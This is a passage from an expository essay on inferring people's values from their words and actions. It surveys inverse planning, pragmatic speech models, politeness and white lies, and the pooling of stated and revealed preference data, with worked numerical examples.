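| People, with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, without instructions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without instructions | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

In one scene, the human could walk straight to the green gem, while the other three gems were behind a red door and a blue door. The human asked, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Before anyone moved, both the model and the participants rated the yellow and blue gems, which were closer to the blue door, as more likely goals. A human who wanted the green gem would have had no reason to ask for help, and one who wanted the red gem would have asked for the red door to be unlocked. Instructions also made participants' judgements more similar.

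The model's makers acknowledge that parts of it are crude. They chose by hand which actions were worth mentioning. They assumed that the speaker always describes the most efficient plan, although real speakers leave things out or describe a less efficient one. They also noticed that a human who stood idle for a few extra turns could distort the inferences.

### From watching to helping

A follow-up, *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), makes the observer a robot that has to infer the human's goal and then help achieve it. The human may now speak at any time and mention only part of the plan, so the robot adds up the probabilities of all the commands that a sentence could express.

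The robot must also avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence. If it assumes that its moves come from the human's joint plan, and it has been standing still, it will conclude that the human wants something that requires no help. So it infers the human's goal only from what the human says and does. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals that remain possible. In one problem, there are two red doors and the human asks the robot to unlock one. The robot can't tell which gem the human wants, so it opens the door that leads to both the blue gem and the green gem.

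The researchers tested this on 30 maze problems and 25 problems in a simulated household. In one household problem, a person sets out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the robot has to work out that three of each are needed. The probabilities below are the ones each method gave to the true goal. Not all of them could reach 1, because the evidence in some problems fits several goals.

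| Evidence used | Mazes | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A hundred people judged the maze problems and gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. The model's inferences about goals correlated with theirs at 0.93, and its choices of how to help correlated at 0.96. In the mazes, robots that used only words, used only actions or took instructions literally needed plans 26% to 68% longer than the model's, and these plans took 18% to 58% more effort from the human. A literal robot asked for "a red key" may fetch any red key in the maze, including a useless one. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, gave the true goal a probability of only 0.29, but much stronger models have since replaced it.

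### Why these tests do not exclude the absurd explanations

In both models, the sentence and the actions depend on the goal only through the plan, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies again. A team that wants to avoid the blue gem but reliably picks the worse option has the same plan as the team that competently pursues it. Both teams would therefore ask for the same door and take the same steps, with the same probabilities.

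Suppose the observer in the small example allows for four teams, the two competent ones and their mirror images, and gives each a starting probability of 0.25. After the sentence and the step, the competent team that wants the blue gem and its mirror image each have a probability of 0.445. The two teams that behave as if they want the red gem have 0.055 each. The evidence distinguishes the two patterns of behaviour, but each team is still exactly as probable as its mirror image, and further instructions and moves would not change that. The evidence would also not rule out an indifferent planner whose fixed list of moves happens to lead to the blue gem.

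Neither research group included such teams in its model. Ying and colleagues tried nine rationality levels, all above zero. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treated the level as uncertain, but gave it a probability distribution over positive numbers only. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), a later paper in the same tradition, defines its planner with β > 0.

That restriction is sensible for building a helpful robot, since players of a treasure hunt can be assumed to want the treasure. But it means that the tests cannot show whether joint modelling excludes degenerate decompositions. The researchers assigned the goals and wrote cooperative instructions for them. The participants whose judgements were compared with the model's could select any of four gems as the team's goal, but could not answer that the team was trying to avoid one. The correlation of 0.96 is good evidence that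 people interpret cooperative teams much as the model does, but not that either could recognise an anti-rational team, because the tests included none.

### Speaking as a choice

In Ying and colleagues' model, the human has no motive for speaking and asks with 95% probability whenever the plan contains something to ask for. An earlier paper, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), proposed a framework that supplies a motive. It treats a sentence as one option among all those the speaker could have chosen, and assumes the speaker chooses in a noisily rational way.

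The reward function assigns values to a robot's behaviours but not to sentences. Jeon and colleagues therefore add a grounding function, which maps each sentence to the set of robot behaviours consistent with it. A sentence's value is the average reward of those behaviours, and the usual formula for noisy rationality then gives the probability that the speaker chooses that sentence.

One of their examples is the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys it, but a speaker who wanted the robot to stay put would probably have said so. We can illustrate how the model reaches this conclusion with invented numbers. Suppose the robot can either stand still or walk round a pond to deliver a parcel, staying dry both ways, and the speaker is choosing between two sentences.

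| | "Do not go into the water" | "Stay where you are" |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours allowed | Standing still, walking round | Standing still |
| Worth to someone who wants the parcel delivered (walking round = 1, standing still = 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Worth to someone who wants the robot to stay put (walking round = 0, standing still = 1) | 0.5 | 1 |

At β = 3, the person who wants the parcel delivered chooses "Do not go into the water" about 82% of the time, and the person who wants the robot to stay put chooses it about 18% of the time. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, a robot that hears this sentence should be about 82% confident that it should set off round the pond. Jeon and colleagues note that their treatment of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard theory of how listeners work out what speakers mean by considering what else the speakers could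 have said.

Joint models combine speech with action by multiplying the probabilities of all the person's choices, spoken or otherwise. This assumes that the choices are independent once the reward function is fixed. Each kind of choice may have its own rationality level.

Words connect to values here through the grounding function and the sign of β. Jeon and colleagues also consider negative values of β, where a person with a very large negative β always picks the worst option. The probability of a choice depends only on β multiplied by the reward, so the mirror image, which reverses the sign of both, gives every sentence and action the same probability. An observer therefore has to assume a sign somewhere, and assuming a positive β for speech is enough, much as assuming truthful reports was.

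The conclusion also depends on which alternatives the observer thinks the speaker had. If "Stay where you are" were not one of them, "Do not go into the water" would not show whether the speaker wanted the robot to move. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who has to guess the options may guess wrong. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) addresses the same problem for actions. When two people share one burrito at a food truck, what an observer concludes depends on what else the observer thinks they could have done. Earlier tests of inverse planning had usually fixed the alternatives in advance, but the researchers use one language model component to propose alternatives that fit the situation and another to evaluate them.

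### Truth and usefulness

In Jeon and colleagues' model, the speaker cares about what the listener will do and has no separate interest in telling the truth. In other models, the speaker aims only to give the listener accurate beliefs. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) found that the usual experiments could not distinguish these two motives, so they designed a game that could. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) used a similar game to test whether people have both motives.

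Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, describe the set-up. A guide helps tourists to choose mushrooms. The guide knows how much each colour and pattern adds to a mushroom's taste, and the tourists don't. The guide may tell a tourist the value of one feature, such as "Spots are +1", and the tourist then picks a mushroom. The guide's reward for a statement is

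λ · helpfulness + (1 − λ) · honesty

Honesty is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Helpfulness is the value of the mushroom the tourist is expected to pick after hearing the statement. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The guide chooses statements in a noisily rational way.

For example, a tourist might choose between a red spotted mushroom worth 1 and a plain blue one worth −2, assuming that any feature the guide hasn't mentioned is worth 0 on average. Saying "Red is 0" would be true but wouldn't help, because the tourist already assumes it. Spots are really worth +1. If the guide says so, a tourist with a rationality level of 1 picks the spotted mushroom 73% of the time, and the expected value is 0.19. If the guide exaggerates and says "Spots are +2", the tourist picks it 88% of the time, and the expected value rises to 0.64. Exaggerating also lowers the guide's honesty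 score from +1 to −1, so in this example the guide does better by exaggerating only if λ is above about 0.82.

In their first experiment, Sumers and colleagues found that participants chose statements that served both motives. In their second, which set the motives against each other, participants made a graded trade-off rather than always putting the same motive first. Similarly, Liu and colleagues note that people often round the time to the nearest five minutes but give the exact time to someone setting a watch.

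This model links words to values by assuming that every sentence has a fixed literal meaning, that the speaker has a positive rationality level, and that the speaker wants the tourist to do well. It restricts λ to between 0 and 1, so the honesty motive is never negative and the model cannot represent a guide who enjoys misleading tourists. The researchers could estimate λ from what people said because they had set the mushrooms' values themselves and knew which statements were false, but nobody has an equivalent way to check what people say about their own values.

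### Kindness and the white lie

Speakers have motives besides truth and usefulness. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) consider Bob, who has recited a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann's true rating is between zero and three hearts. She wants to inform Bob and also to make him feel good. In the simpler of the paper's two speaker models, the value of informing him is the logarithm of the probability he assigns to her true rating after hearing her answer, and the value of kindness is the number of hearts he then expects.

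Suppose the poem deserves one heart, and Ann can say "It was bad" or "It was good". If she says "bad", Bob gives a probability of 0.475 to zero hearts, 0.475 to one and 0.05 to two. If she says "good", he gives 0.05 to one heart, 0.475 to two and 0.475 to three. (These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the small cost that the researchers attach to longer phrases.)

| | "It was bad" | "It was good" |
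|---|---|---|
| Value for informing Bob | −0.74 | −3.00 |
| Value for being kind to Bob | 0.58 | 2.43 |
| Total with 50% weight on informing | −0.08 | −0.29 |
| Total with 40% weight on informing | 0.05 | 0.26 |

If Ann puts half of her weight on informing, she is more likely to tell Bob that the poem was bad. If she puts 40% on it, she is more likely to tell a white lie. With that same 40%, she would have said "It was good" and meant it if the poem had deserved two hearts. Her values and her planner are the same in both 40% cases, and only the poem differs.

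Now suppose that Ann praises Bob's poem but goes home and reads a different poet. In the earlier table of signs, this mismatch required a mistake or a wish to mislead. Ann has made no mistake, and informing Bob still has a positive weight in her reward function, but kindness outweighs it. A single sign for the honesty motive is therefore not enough to describe a speaker who has several motives for saying the same thing.

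Yoon and colleagues' full model adds a third motive, the wish to appear both kind and informative. They tested it on 202 people, who learned how many hearts Ann thought a performance deserved and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. The participants then predicted what she would say, choosing between "It was" and "It wasn't" and then between "terrible", "bad", "good" and "amazing". When Ann wanted to be both informative and kind about a bad performance, people often picked phrases such as "It wasn't terrible". Only the model with all three motives reproduced this preference. It accounted for 97% of the variance in people's answers, and the data were at least 50,000 times more likely under it than under the next best version. The estimated weight on kindness was 0.02 when Ann wanted to be informative and 0.31 when she wanted to be kind, but the third motive had the largest weight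 in every condition.

The participants predicted Ann's words from her opinion, whereas an observer of values has to infer her opinion from her words. Yoon and colleagues' model also includes a listener who does this, inferring the rating and the speaker's motives together. If Ann says "amazing", the poem may be excellent or she may be kind, and Bob can't easily tell which. "Terrible" is much easier to interpret, since kindness is unlikely to produce it. Words are informative in this model because they have literal meanings, which the researchers measured by asking a separate group of people, and because Ann's rationality level is again positive. *The alignment model of indirect communication* describes politeness models in the same general form, with one weight that divides the speaker's concern between informing listeners and pleasing them.

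### Models since 2025

Ying and colleagues' observer chose between four gems. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that infers which dish a person wants without being given a list of options. If the person says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and boils some water, a language model proposes dishes that would fit and scores how well each agrees with the words and actions so far. It adds and removes dishes as the person says and does more.

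This robot can also ask questions. It decides when to ask by weighing its uncertainty about the dish against a penalty for interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls. It picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, such as whether the sauce should be red or white. Ghose and colleagues report significantly fewer mistakes than with methods that used only words, only actions or only dialogue. The robot plans ahead by searching through possible sequences of human and robot actions, but it has no explicit model of how a person's goals produce their words and actions. It links words, actions and goals entirely through the language model's learned associations, which also supply any assumption that people ask for the dinner they want.

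Other recent work infers the reward function itself. *Masked IRL (2025)* learns rewards from demonstrations that people have labelled with a description of their preference. It assumes that the demonstrators are noisily rational, and it links words to values through the pairing of labels with demonstrations.

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines words with physical corrections. When a driver in a semi-autonomous car nudges the wheel near some roadworks, the nudge could mean that they want to avoid the traffic cones, change lanes or stay close to a puddle. If the driver also says "Stay far from the cones!", a language model estimates which features the remark is about and how much the driver wants the weights of those features in the reward function to change, and it assigns a confidence level to that interpretation.

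The system treats the language model's estimate as a noisy measurement of the difference between the driver's true weights and the car's current ones. For a single weight, with the uncertainty about it before the intervention set to 1, the best estimate of the change is

(c + m/v) / (1 + 1/v)

where c is the change that the nudge alone suggests, m is the change that the words suggest, and v is the variance of the error in the words. If c = 0.5 and m = 2, a fairly clear remark with v = 1 gives a change of 1.25. A vague "Stay away!" with v = 9 gives 0.65, which is close to what the nudge would have given without any words.

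In simulated driving and robot manipulation, this method reduced the error in the inferred rewards by more than 70% compared with methods that used corrections alone or combined the two sources by simpler rules. Participants in two user studies also preferred the behaviour it learned.

Of all these models, Abi Nader and colleagues' comes closest to stating the truthful-report assumption as an equation. They assume that the driver compares the car's behaviour with their own preferences and chooses words that, if understood, would move the car's weights towards the true ones. Under this assumption, a remark may be vague or the language model may misread it, but the errors scatter evenly around the truth. If a driver who secretly wanted to hit the cones said "Stay far from the cones!", the system would treat the remark as evidence that the driver wanted to avoid them.

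## What does agreement between words and deeds establish?

When a person's words and actions point to the same goal, a joint model assigns a higher probability to that goal. How much higher it should be depends on whether the words and actions could both be wrong for the same reason.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose an observer has no idea whether the dieter prefers fruit or cake. Her choice of food points to the wrong answer 20% of the time, and so does what she says about it. Either source alone would make the observer 80% confident. If the errors are independent, both sources are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). An observer who sees her choose fruit and hears her praise it should therefore have a confidence of

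0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94%

Now suppose that 10% of the time a single cause, such as pressure from friends, makes her both choose and praise the food she likes less. The rest of the time, each source errs independently one time in nine, so its total error rate stays at 20%.

| | Independent errors | One cause misleads both 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 71% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 11% |
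| They disagree | 32% | 18% |
| Confidence when they agree | 94% | 86% |

The shared cause makes her words and deeds agree more often, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence. If the shared cause produced all of the errors, her words and deeds would always agree, and listening to her would add nothing to the 80% that the observer had from watching her.

An observer who wrongly assumes independence can become even more overconfident by estimating the error rates from how often the sources agree. With the shared cause, they agree 82% of the time. Independent sources would agree that often if each erred only about 10% of the time, so this observer would be 99% confident in what the sources agree on, when the confidence should be 86%.

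Adding more sources of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. If ten sources with independent errors of 20% all agreed, the observer could be almost certain. But if a shared cause can mislead all ten at once, their agreement justifies a confidence of only 73%, which is less than one source gives alone. Ten sources that otherwise each err one time in nine are unlikely to all be right, so perfect agreement is some evidence that the shared cause has misled them.

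The observer also has to assume that each source is usually right. On yes-or-no questions, two independent sources agree in 68% of cases whether each is right or wrong 80% of the time, so the observer can't rule out the sign-reversed reading of the dieter by counting agreements.

### Causes that words and deeds share

Social pressure affects both whether people vote and what they say about voting. *Voting to Tell Others* (DellaVigna, List and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people vote partly because others will ask them about it. People could have this motive if they are proud to say they voted or ashamed to admit they didn't, and if they dislike lying. The researchers went door to door asking people whether they had voted. They varied whether a flyer announced the survey in advance, what the flyer said, how long the survey took, how much it paid, and what people could gain by lying.

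*Voting to Tell Others* estimates that voting in order to tell others was worth $5 to $15 to people in the 2010 congressional election. According to the trial's registry entry, this motive added two percentage points to turnout. In a further experiment, the researchers told potential voters before an election that they would be asked later whether they had voted, and found suggestive evidence that this increased turnout.

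An observer who wants to know whether someone cares who wins an election might count their vote and their talk about voting as two separate pieces of evidence. For some people, though, both come from a wish to look like a good citizen. That wish is a value too, but it doesn't show whether they care who wins. Still, two percentage points is a small share of the vote, so most voters must have had other reasons.

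People may also act and speak to suit their image of themselves, even when nobody is watching. A man who thinks of himself as an outdoor type may buy hiking boots and say he loves hiking, even though he doesn't enjoy it.

A third possibility is that what people say changes what they do. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner, Miles and four co-authors, 2016) combined 116 published tests of whether asking people about their intentions affects their later behaviour, and found a small positive effect of 0.24 standard deviations on average. If 50% of people would have done something without being asked, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 60%. *Can answering questions change health behaviours?* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues) found a smaller effect of 0.14 across 96 studies, which would raise 50% to about 56%.

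The evidence is mixed on whether people act on their answers in order to be consistent. Wood and colleagues found little support for cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against what one has said or believes. Sprott and colleagues examined 104 studies in *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question-behavior effect* and found varying degrees of support for four kinds of explanation, including consistency. Whatever the mechanism, someone who says they will give blood and then does may have done so partly because somebody asked.

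An observer can't detect these causes by measuring how closely words and deeds agree, because a person's values also influence both. If someone chooses fruit and praises it because they love it, their words and deeds will also agree more often than by chance. Varying the suspected cause helps more. A researcher can ask people in private, survey them without warning, or question one half of a group and watch the other half. The last method avoids the effect of the question, but it reveals only the group's preferences, not those of any one member.

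### What noisy rationality leaves open

Even if words and deeds have no misleading cause in common, there is a limit to what an observer can learn from them. Let d be how much more the dieter values fruit than cake, and let β_a and β_s be her rationality levels for acting and speaking. Under noisy rationality, the logarithm of the odds that she picks fruit is her rationality level multiplied by d:

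ln(odds that she chooses fruit) = β_a · d

ln(odds that she says she prefers fruit) = β_s · d

Dividing the second line by the first gives β_s / β_a, because d cancels. So the observer can learn how reliable her speech is relative to her actions without knowing what she values. If she chooses fruit 73% of the time and says she prefers it 95% of the time, the two logarithms are about 1 and 3, so her rationality level for speech is about three times her level for action. But three different kinds of people would produce these same percentages.

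| | d | β_a | β_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefers fruit | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Strongly prefers fruit but is less reliable | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Prefers cake and is anti-rational | −1 | −1 | −3 |

In general, multiplying the reward function by any nonzero number and dividing both levels by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. Watching her for longer would give more precise estimates of the 73% and the 95%, but it would not tell these three people apart. The reward function's sign matters for the reasons already given. Its scale matters if, for example, a host can serve only one dessert and has to weigh the dieter's wishes against another guest's.

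Adding more kinds of evidence leaves the same ambiguity. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, as noisily rational choices. If all six express the same reward, an observer can estimate five ratios between their rationality levels, but the overall scale and sign remain unknown.

The ratio also has this meaning only if speech and action express the same reward. If the dieter praises fruit partly to please her doctor, her words reflect a larger d than her meals do, and she will seem more reliable in speech than she is. Other choices provide a partial check. If her ratio is 3 for fruit and cake, it should also be 3 for tea and coffee, and for stairs and lifts. If it varies, either her speech and actions express different rewards or the rationality levels aren't constant.

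### How economists estimate the ratio

Transport economists have estimated such ratios for decades because they want to combine surveys with records of real choices. Those records reveal little about products that don't exist yet, and in real markets cost and travel time often rise and fall together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A survey can offer any combination, but people may answer differently when no money is at stake. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990), in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions*, proposed fitting one model to both kinds of data. They found that commuters' stated intentions helped predict how they would travel, provided the model corrected for biases and errors in the answers.

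Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, applied the method to a rail operator that wanted to know how many bus and car travellers would switch if it ran more high-grade trains. In a slightly simplified form, the model gives an option these values, before random noise:

Real journey: b · x + a · w

Survey answer: μ · (b · x + c · z)

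The attributes that matter in both settings, such as time and cost, are in x, and their weights are in b. The term w covers influences on real journeys only, while z covers survey biases and services that travellers can't yet use. The ratio β_s / β_a is μ. In survey data alone, μ and b appear only as a product, so nobody can separate them. The researchers therefore set the scale for real journeys to 1, require b to be the same in both lines, and find the values that make all the observed choices most probable.

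The estimate of μ from 255 real choices and 434 survey choices was 1.33, which was not significantly different from 1, so there was no evidence that the survey choices were noisier than the real ones. The estimated value of an hour was less consistent. Business travellers would pay about 1,500 yen to save an hour based on their real journeys, 400 yen based on the survey, and 560 yen based on the combined model. A different scale can't explain this gap, because multiplying the weights on time and cost by the same number leaves the price of an hour unchanged. However, both estimates were too imprecise to show that the travellers valued time differently in the two settings.

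The estimated ratio can also depend heavily on the rest of the model. *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles* (Brownstone, Bunch and Train, 1999) combined 4,656 survey choices by Californian households with 607 later car purchases. In a standard model, the ratio was 0.45, so the answers looked much noisier than the purchases. That model treated differences in taste as noise. When the model instead allowed households to differ in their tastes for fuels and running costs, the ratio rose to 1.63, and the answers looked less noisy than the purchases.

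Brownstone and colleagues explain that setting the scale by the real market is a convention. It suits their purpose of forecasting purchases, but treating purchases as the standard for what people value is a normative assumption. In the survey, people preferred cleaner cars, while purchases seemed to show a preference for dirtier ones, probably because older cars pollute more and the model could not separate age from pollution. So their forecasts used the survey's weight for pollution, but the purchases' weights for body types such as vans and sports cars.

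They also looked for unexplained influences shared by a household's answer and its purchase, and found none. This is weak evidence against a common cause, since they had only one answer and one purchase per household. *Combining RP and SP data* (2007) warns of biases in a popular shortcut for estimating the ratio, and contrasts it with a more flexible model that allows for repeated choices by the same person.

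Economists often use a likelihood ratio test to decide whether pooling is justified. The test compares how well a model fits the data when both sources must share the same weights with how well it fits when each source has its own. Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018) tried this in *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity*, using simulated shoppers whose true preferences they had set. In one case, the survey answers made a feature look twice as valuable to the shoppers as it was. The purchases were also misleading, because the more expensive products had an attractive quality, such as good styling, that the model did not include. This made buyers seem less bothered by price than they were, and more willing to pay for everything else.

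When both sources overstated the feature's value by about the same amount, the test rejected pooling in 12% of the simulations, compared with 11% when both sources were accurate. The two errors were unrelated, so words and deeds can agree on a wrong answer even without a common cause.

The test also rejected pooling when it shouldn't have. It did so every time when the survey understated the feature's value and the purchases overstated it, although the pooled estimate was closer to the truth than either source alone. It did so 81% of the time when all the simulated buyers had chosen from the same set of products, as car buyers in a given year do, even though the survey and market preferences were identical. Agreement in such a test is therefore weak evidence that both sources are right, and disagreement is weak evidence that combining them is a mistake.

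### Measuring rationality against a known goal

An observer who knows what a person is trying to achieve can measure that person's rationality level, not just a ratio. Ghosal and colleagues used this method in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They gave a person a known reward function, for example by assigning values to the coloured squares of a maze, and asked for feedback based on it. They then found the rationality level that made this feedback most probable, and used it to infer rewards they didn't know.

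In simulations, they did this separately for demonstrations of a route, comparisons of two routes, and decisions about when to stop a robot. Even when the simulated people were very noisy, inferences from the fitted levels were about as good as inferences from the true ones.

Overestimating the level did more harm than underestimating it, because it gives mistakes too much weight. If someone prefers one option by one unit but picks the other by mistake, the observer's odds shift towards the opposite preference by a factor of e^β, which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 20 at β = 3. If an observer assigns the dieter a level of 3 for speech and 1 for meals, one polite remark about a cake cancels three meals of fruit.

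Ghosal and colleagues also tested people whose errors were systematic. Fitting the rationality level improved inferences about people who were short-sighted and people who attended only to the most intense part of an experience. It did not help with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than a model that was given the exact bias, so a rationality level is only a rough substitute for a description of someone's particular mistakes.

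A study of seven people then used slippery controls to make demonstrations difficult. Fitting the level helped with demonstrations but made little difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. None of this feedback was ordinary speech, but the same difference could plausibly exist between saying that one wants to eat less cake and actually eating less.

The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes they can "incept" a reward function into someone's head. This assumption also determines the sign of the reward, meaning whether the participant is taken to be seeking something or avoiding it. A participant who was told to seek red squares but secretly tried to avoid them, and failed, would look perfectly competent. The method excludes this case only by assuming that people adopt the goals they are given.

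### Trusting one button

Outside an experiment, an observer usually can't assign people goals, but may be able to trust one kind of behaviour. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) took this approach to Twitter notifications. Clicks and replies are ambiguous, since people also reply when they are angry and watch videos because they can't resist them. But users could also click "See less often" on a notification. The researchers assumed that nobody clicks this on a notification they value, and used these clicks to work out what the other behaviour meant.

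For example, suppose users value half of their notifications and click "See less often" on 5% of all notifications, but never on ones they value. They then click it on 10% of the notifications they don't value. Suppose also that they click it on only 2% of the notifications they reply to. If replying doesn't itself affect the use of the button, then 2/10, or 20%, of the notifications they reply to are unwanted, and users value the other 80%. The observer can calculate this without first deciding whether a reply is a good sign.

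Milli and colleagues need three conditions for the anchor to work:

1. The anchor must carry information about value whatever else the user has done.
2. The anchor must not influence the other behaviour in the model. This is plausible for "See less often", because it is usually the last thing a user does with a notification.
3. Once a user has clicked the anchor, the behaviour that led up to the click must add no further information about value. Someone who opens a notification and then clicks "See less often" must be no more likely to have valued it than someone who clicks without opening it.

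They also need a correct diagram of which behaviours influence which, and the results depended heavily on it. Under a model that assumed behaviours were independent of one another once value was known, almost none of them counted as signs of value. A second model included the obvious dependencies, such as having to open a notification before replying, but opening a notification still counted as evidence against valuing it. The researchers realised that users often open a notification to find out whether they want it, and only then click "See less often".

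In the same example, suppose users click the button on 6% of the notifications they open. Dividing by the usual 10% suggests that 60% of these were unwanted. But if opening an unwanted notification raises the chance of a click to 15%, the right figure is 6/15, or 40%. After Milli and colleagues added this link to their diagram, the estimated probability that a user valued a notification rose from 0.44 to 0.69 if they had opened it, and from 0.57 to 0.93 if they had replied to it.

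The researchers could not get all the numbers from the button alone, so they also set the overall share of valued notifications at one half, which they say mainly affects the scale of the results. They estimated how often users open notifications they value by comparing notifications sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this approach heuristic and advise using it with care.

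The researchers' main evidence that the model works is that its results look sensible, for example that a reply is a stronger sign of value than a click. This evidence is reassuring, but it relies on their own view of what users value. They suggest other checks, such as comparing the results with what users say in surveys.

The choice of anchor also partly determines what "value" means. People used Twitter's "favorite" button to bookmark tweets and end conversations, so clicking it didn't always mean they valued the tweet. And if the dieter watches cake videos every evening but clicks "See less often" on them, the model will count her as not valuing them. That may well be right, but it follows from the decision to treat her clicks on the button, rather than her viewing, as evidence of what she values.

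### Fewer assumptions

An anchor still lets an observer interpret every click, reply and minute of viewing using a single assumption about value, together with a diagram and some background estimates. Without it, the observer would need a separate assumption about what each one shows. Similarly, if speech and action express the same reward, knowing the rationality level of one gives the level of the other.

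The number of assumptions another source can replace depends on how much its errors differ from those of the sources already used. If the dieter's words and meals have the same biases, listening to her reduces the random error but leaves the biases in place. Martin's comparison of actions with approvals can reveal a bias only where the two are biased differently.

An observer has to make some assumptions no matter how many sources they have. To use one source to calibrate another, they must assume something about how the two are related. They must also trust at least one source, or some background belief about people, before any of the others can show what the person values.

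## What should be inferred when words and deeds conflict?

Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she almost always eats cake. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) use this example in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* to ask what an observer should believe about her values. An observer who only listened to her would be confident that she prefers toast, while one who only watched her would be confident that she prefers cake, and at least one of them would be wrong. Shah's earlier suggestion that speech and action should mostly agree needs a rule for cases like this.

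### Why Alice might say toast and eat cake

Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention two explanations for why Alice might say she wants toast but choose cake. She may have said it only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but choose cake in moments of weakness. She could also be mistaken about a fact, or her words and choices could concern different occasions.

| Explanation | What she values | Evidence that would support it |
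|---|---|---|
| She wants to impress people | Cake | She says she wants cake when she answers anonymously |
| She gives in to temptation | Toast | She picks toast when ordering a day ahead, but cake at the counter |
| She thinks the cake is healthy | Healthy food | She switches to toast after reading the ingredients |
| She means different occasions | Toast at breakfast, cake after work | The conflict disappears when the question names the occasion |

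Before testing any of these, the observer should check that they have understood her, because some apparent conflicts are just misunderstandings. In one of Abi Nader and colleagues' driving sessions, a participant pronounced "cone" as "coin", and the system recovered the meaning because the scene contained a cone and no coins. *Masked IRL* similarly uses demonstrations to clarify vague instructions.

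The evidence in the table can distinguish the explanations only in their simplest forms. Suppose Alice orders toast when she plans a day ahead and cake when she is at the counter, whether or not anyone is watching. Like the dieter, she may be giving in to temptation at the counter or being too strict when she plans. Her values may also change by lunchtime, so that each order is right when she makes it. Each account can predict the same words and choices in every situation, so no observation can tell them apart. But a café owner who has yesterday's order for toast and now hears Alice ask for cake would need to know which account is true to decide what to serve her.

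Insincerity can be just as hard to separate from weakness of will. If Alice wants to impress herself as well as her friends, she will say "toast" in an anonymous survey too, and may even order it in advance. Someone who values toast and lacks willpower would do the same.

Instability in people's answers does not clearly explain the gap between their words and deeds. If changing preferences explained most conflicts, one might expect the gap to be widest among people whose answers change over time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) grouped people by how stable their responses were and compared the importance they said they gave to each factor with the importance that a model inferred from their decisions. The gap differed between the groups on one measure, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), but did not differ significantly when the researchers compared only the order of the factors.

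### Why multiplying the evidence fails

The joint models described earlier multiply the probability of a person's words by the probability of their actions. This works if the model is right about how the person came to say and do those things. A misspecified model, one that is wrong about this, can produce a confident answer that neither the words nor the actions support.

Let θ be how much more Alice values toast than cake. Suppose an observer estimates θ as +1 from her words and −1 from her choices, and believes that each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If all values of θ were equally likely beforehand, combining the estimates gives a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1/√2, or about 0.07. The observer is now 95% sure that θ lies between −0.14 and 0.14, meaning Alice hardly cares which she eats, even though 0 is ten of the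 original standard deviations away from each estimate.

The table shows how this happens. Each entry is the height of a bell curve as a fraction of its peak.

| Value of θ | Fit with her words | Fit with her choices | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (prefers toast) | 1 | e^−200 | e^−200 |
| 0 (indifferent) | e^−50 | e^−50 | e^−100 |
| −1 (prefers cake) | e^−200 | 1 | e^−200 |

All three products are extremely small. That should be a warning, because two sources with errors of about 0.1 would essentially never end up 2 apart. But Bayes' rule rescales the products so that the probabilities add up to one, which removes any sign of how small they were. Only their ratios affect the result, and indifference fits e^100 times better than either preference.

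One remedy is to allow for the possibility that a source is useless. Suppose the observer gives each source a 5% chance of being useless, in which case its estimate could fall anywhere between −2 and +2 with equal probability. The same evidence now gives a 49% probability that θ is near +1, a 49% probability that it is near −1, and about 3% for everything else. This is much more sensible, but the answer depends heavily on the assumed failure rates. If the observer thinks that Alice's words are useless 20% of the time and her choices 5% of the time, the probabilities become 17% for toast and 79% for cake. The observer can't learn these rates from the conflict alone, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that a perfect model of human biases is very hard to get.

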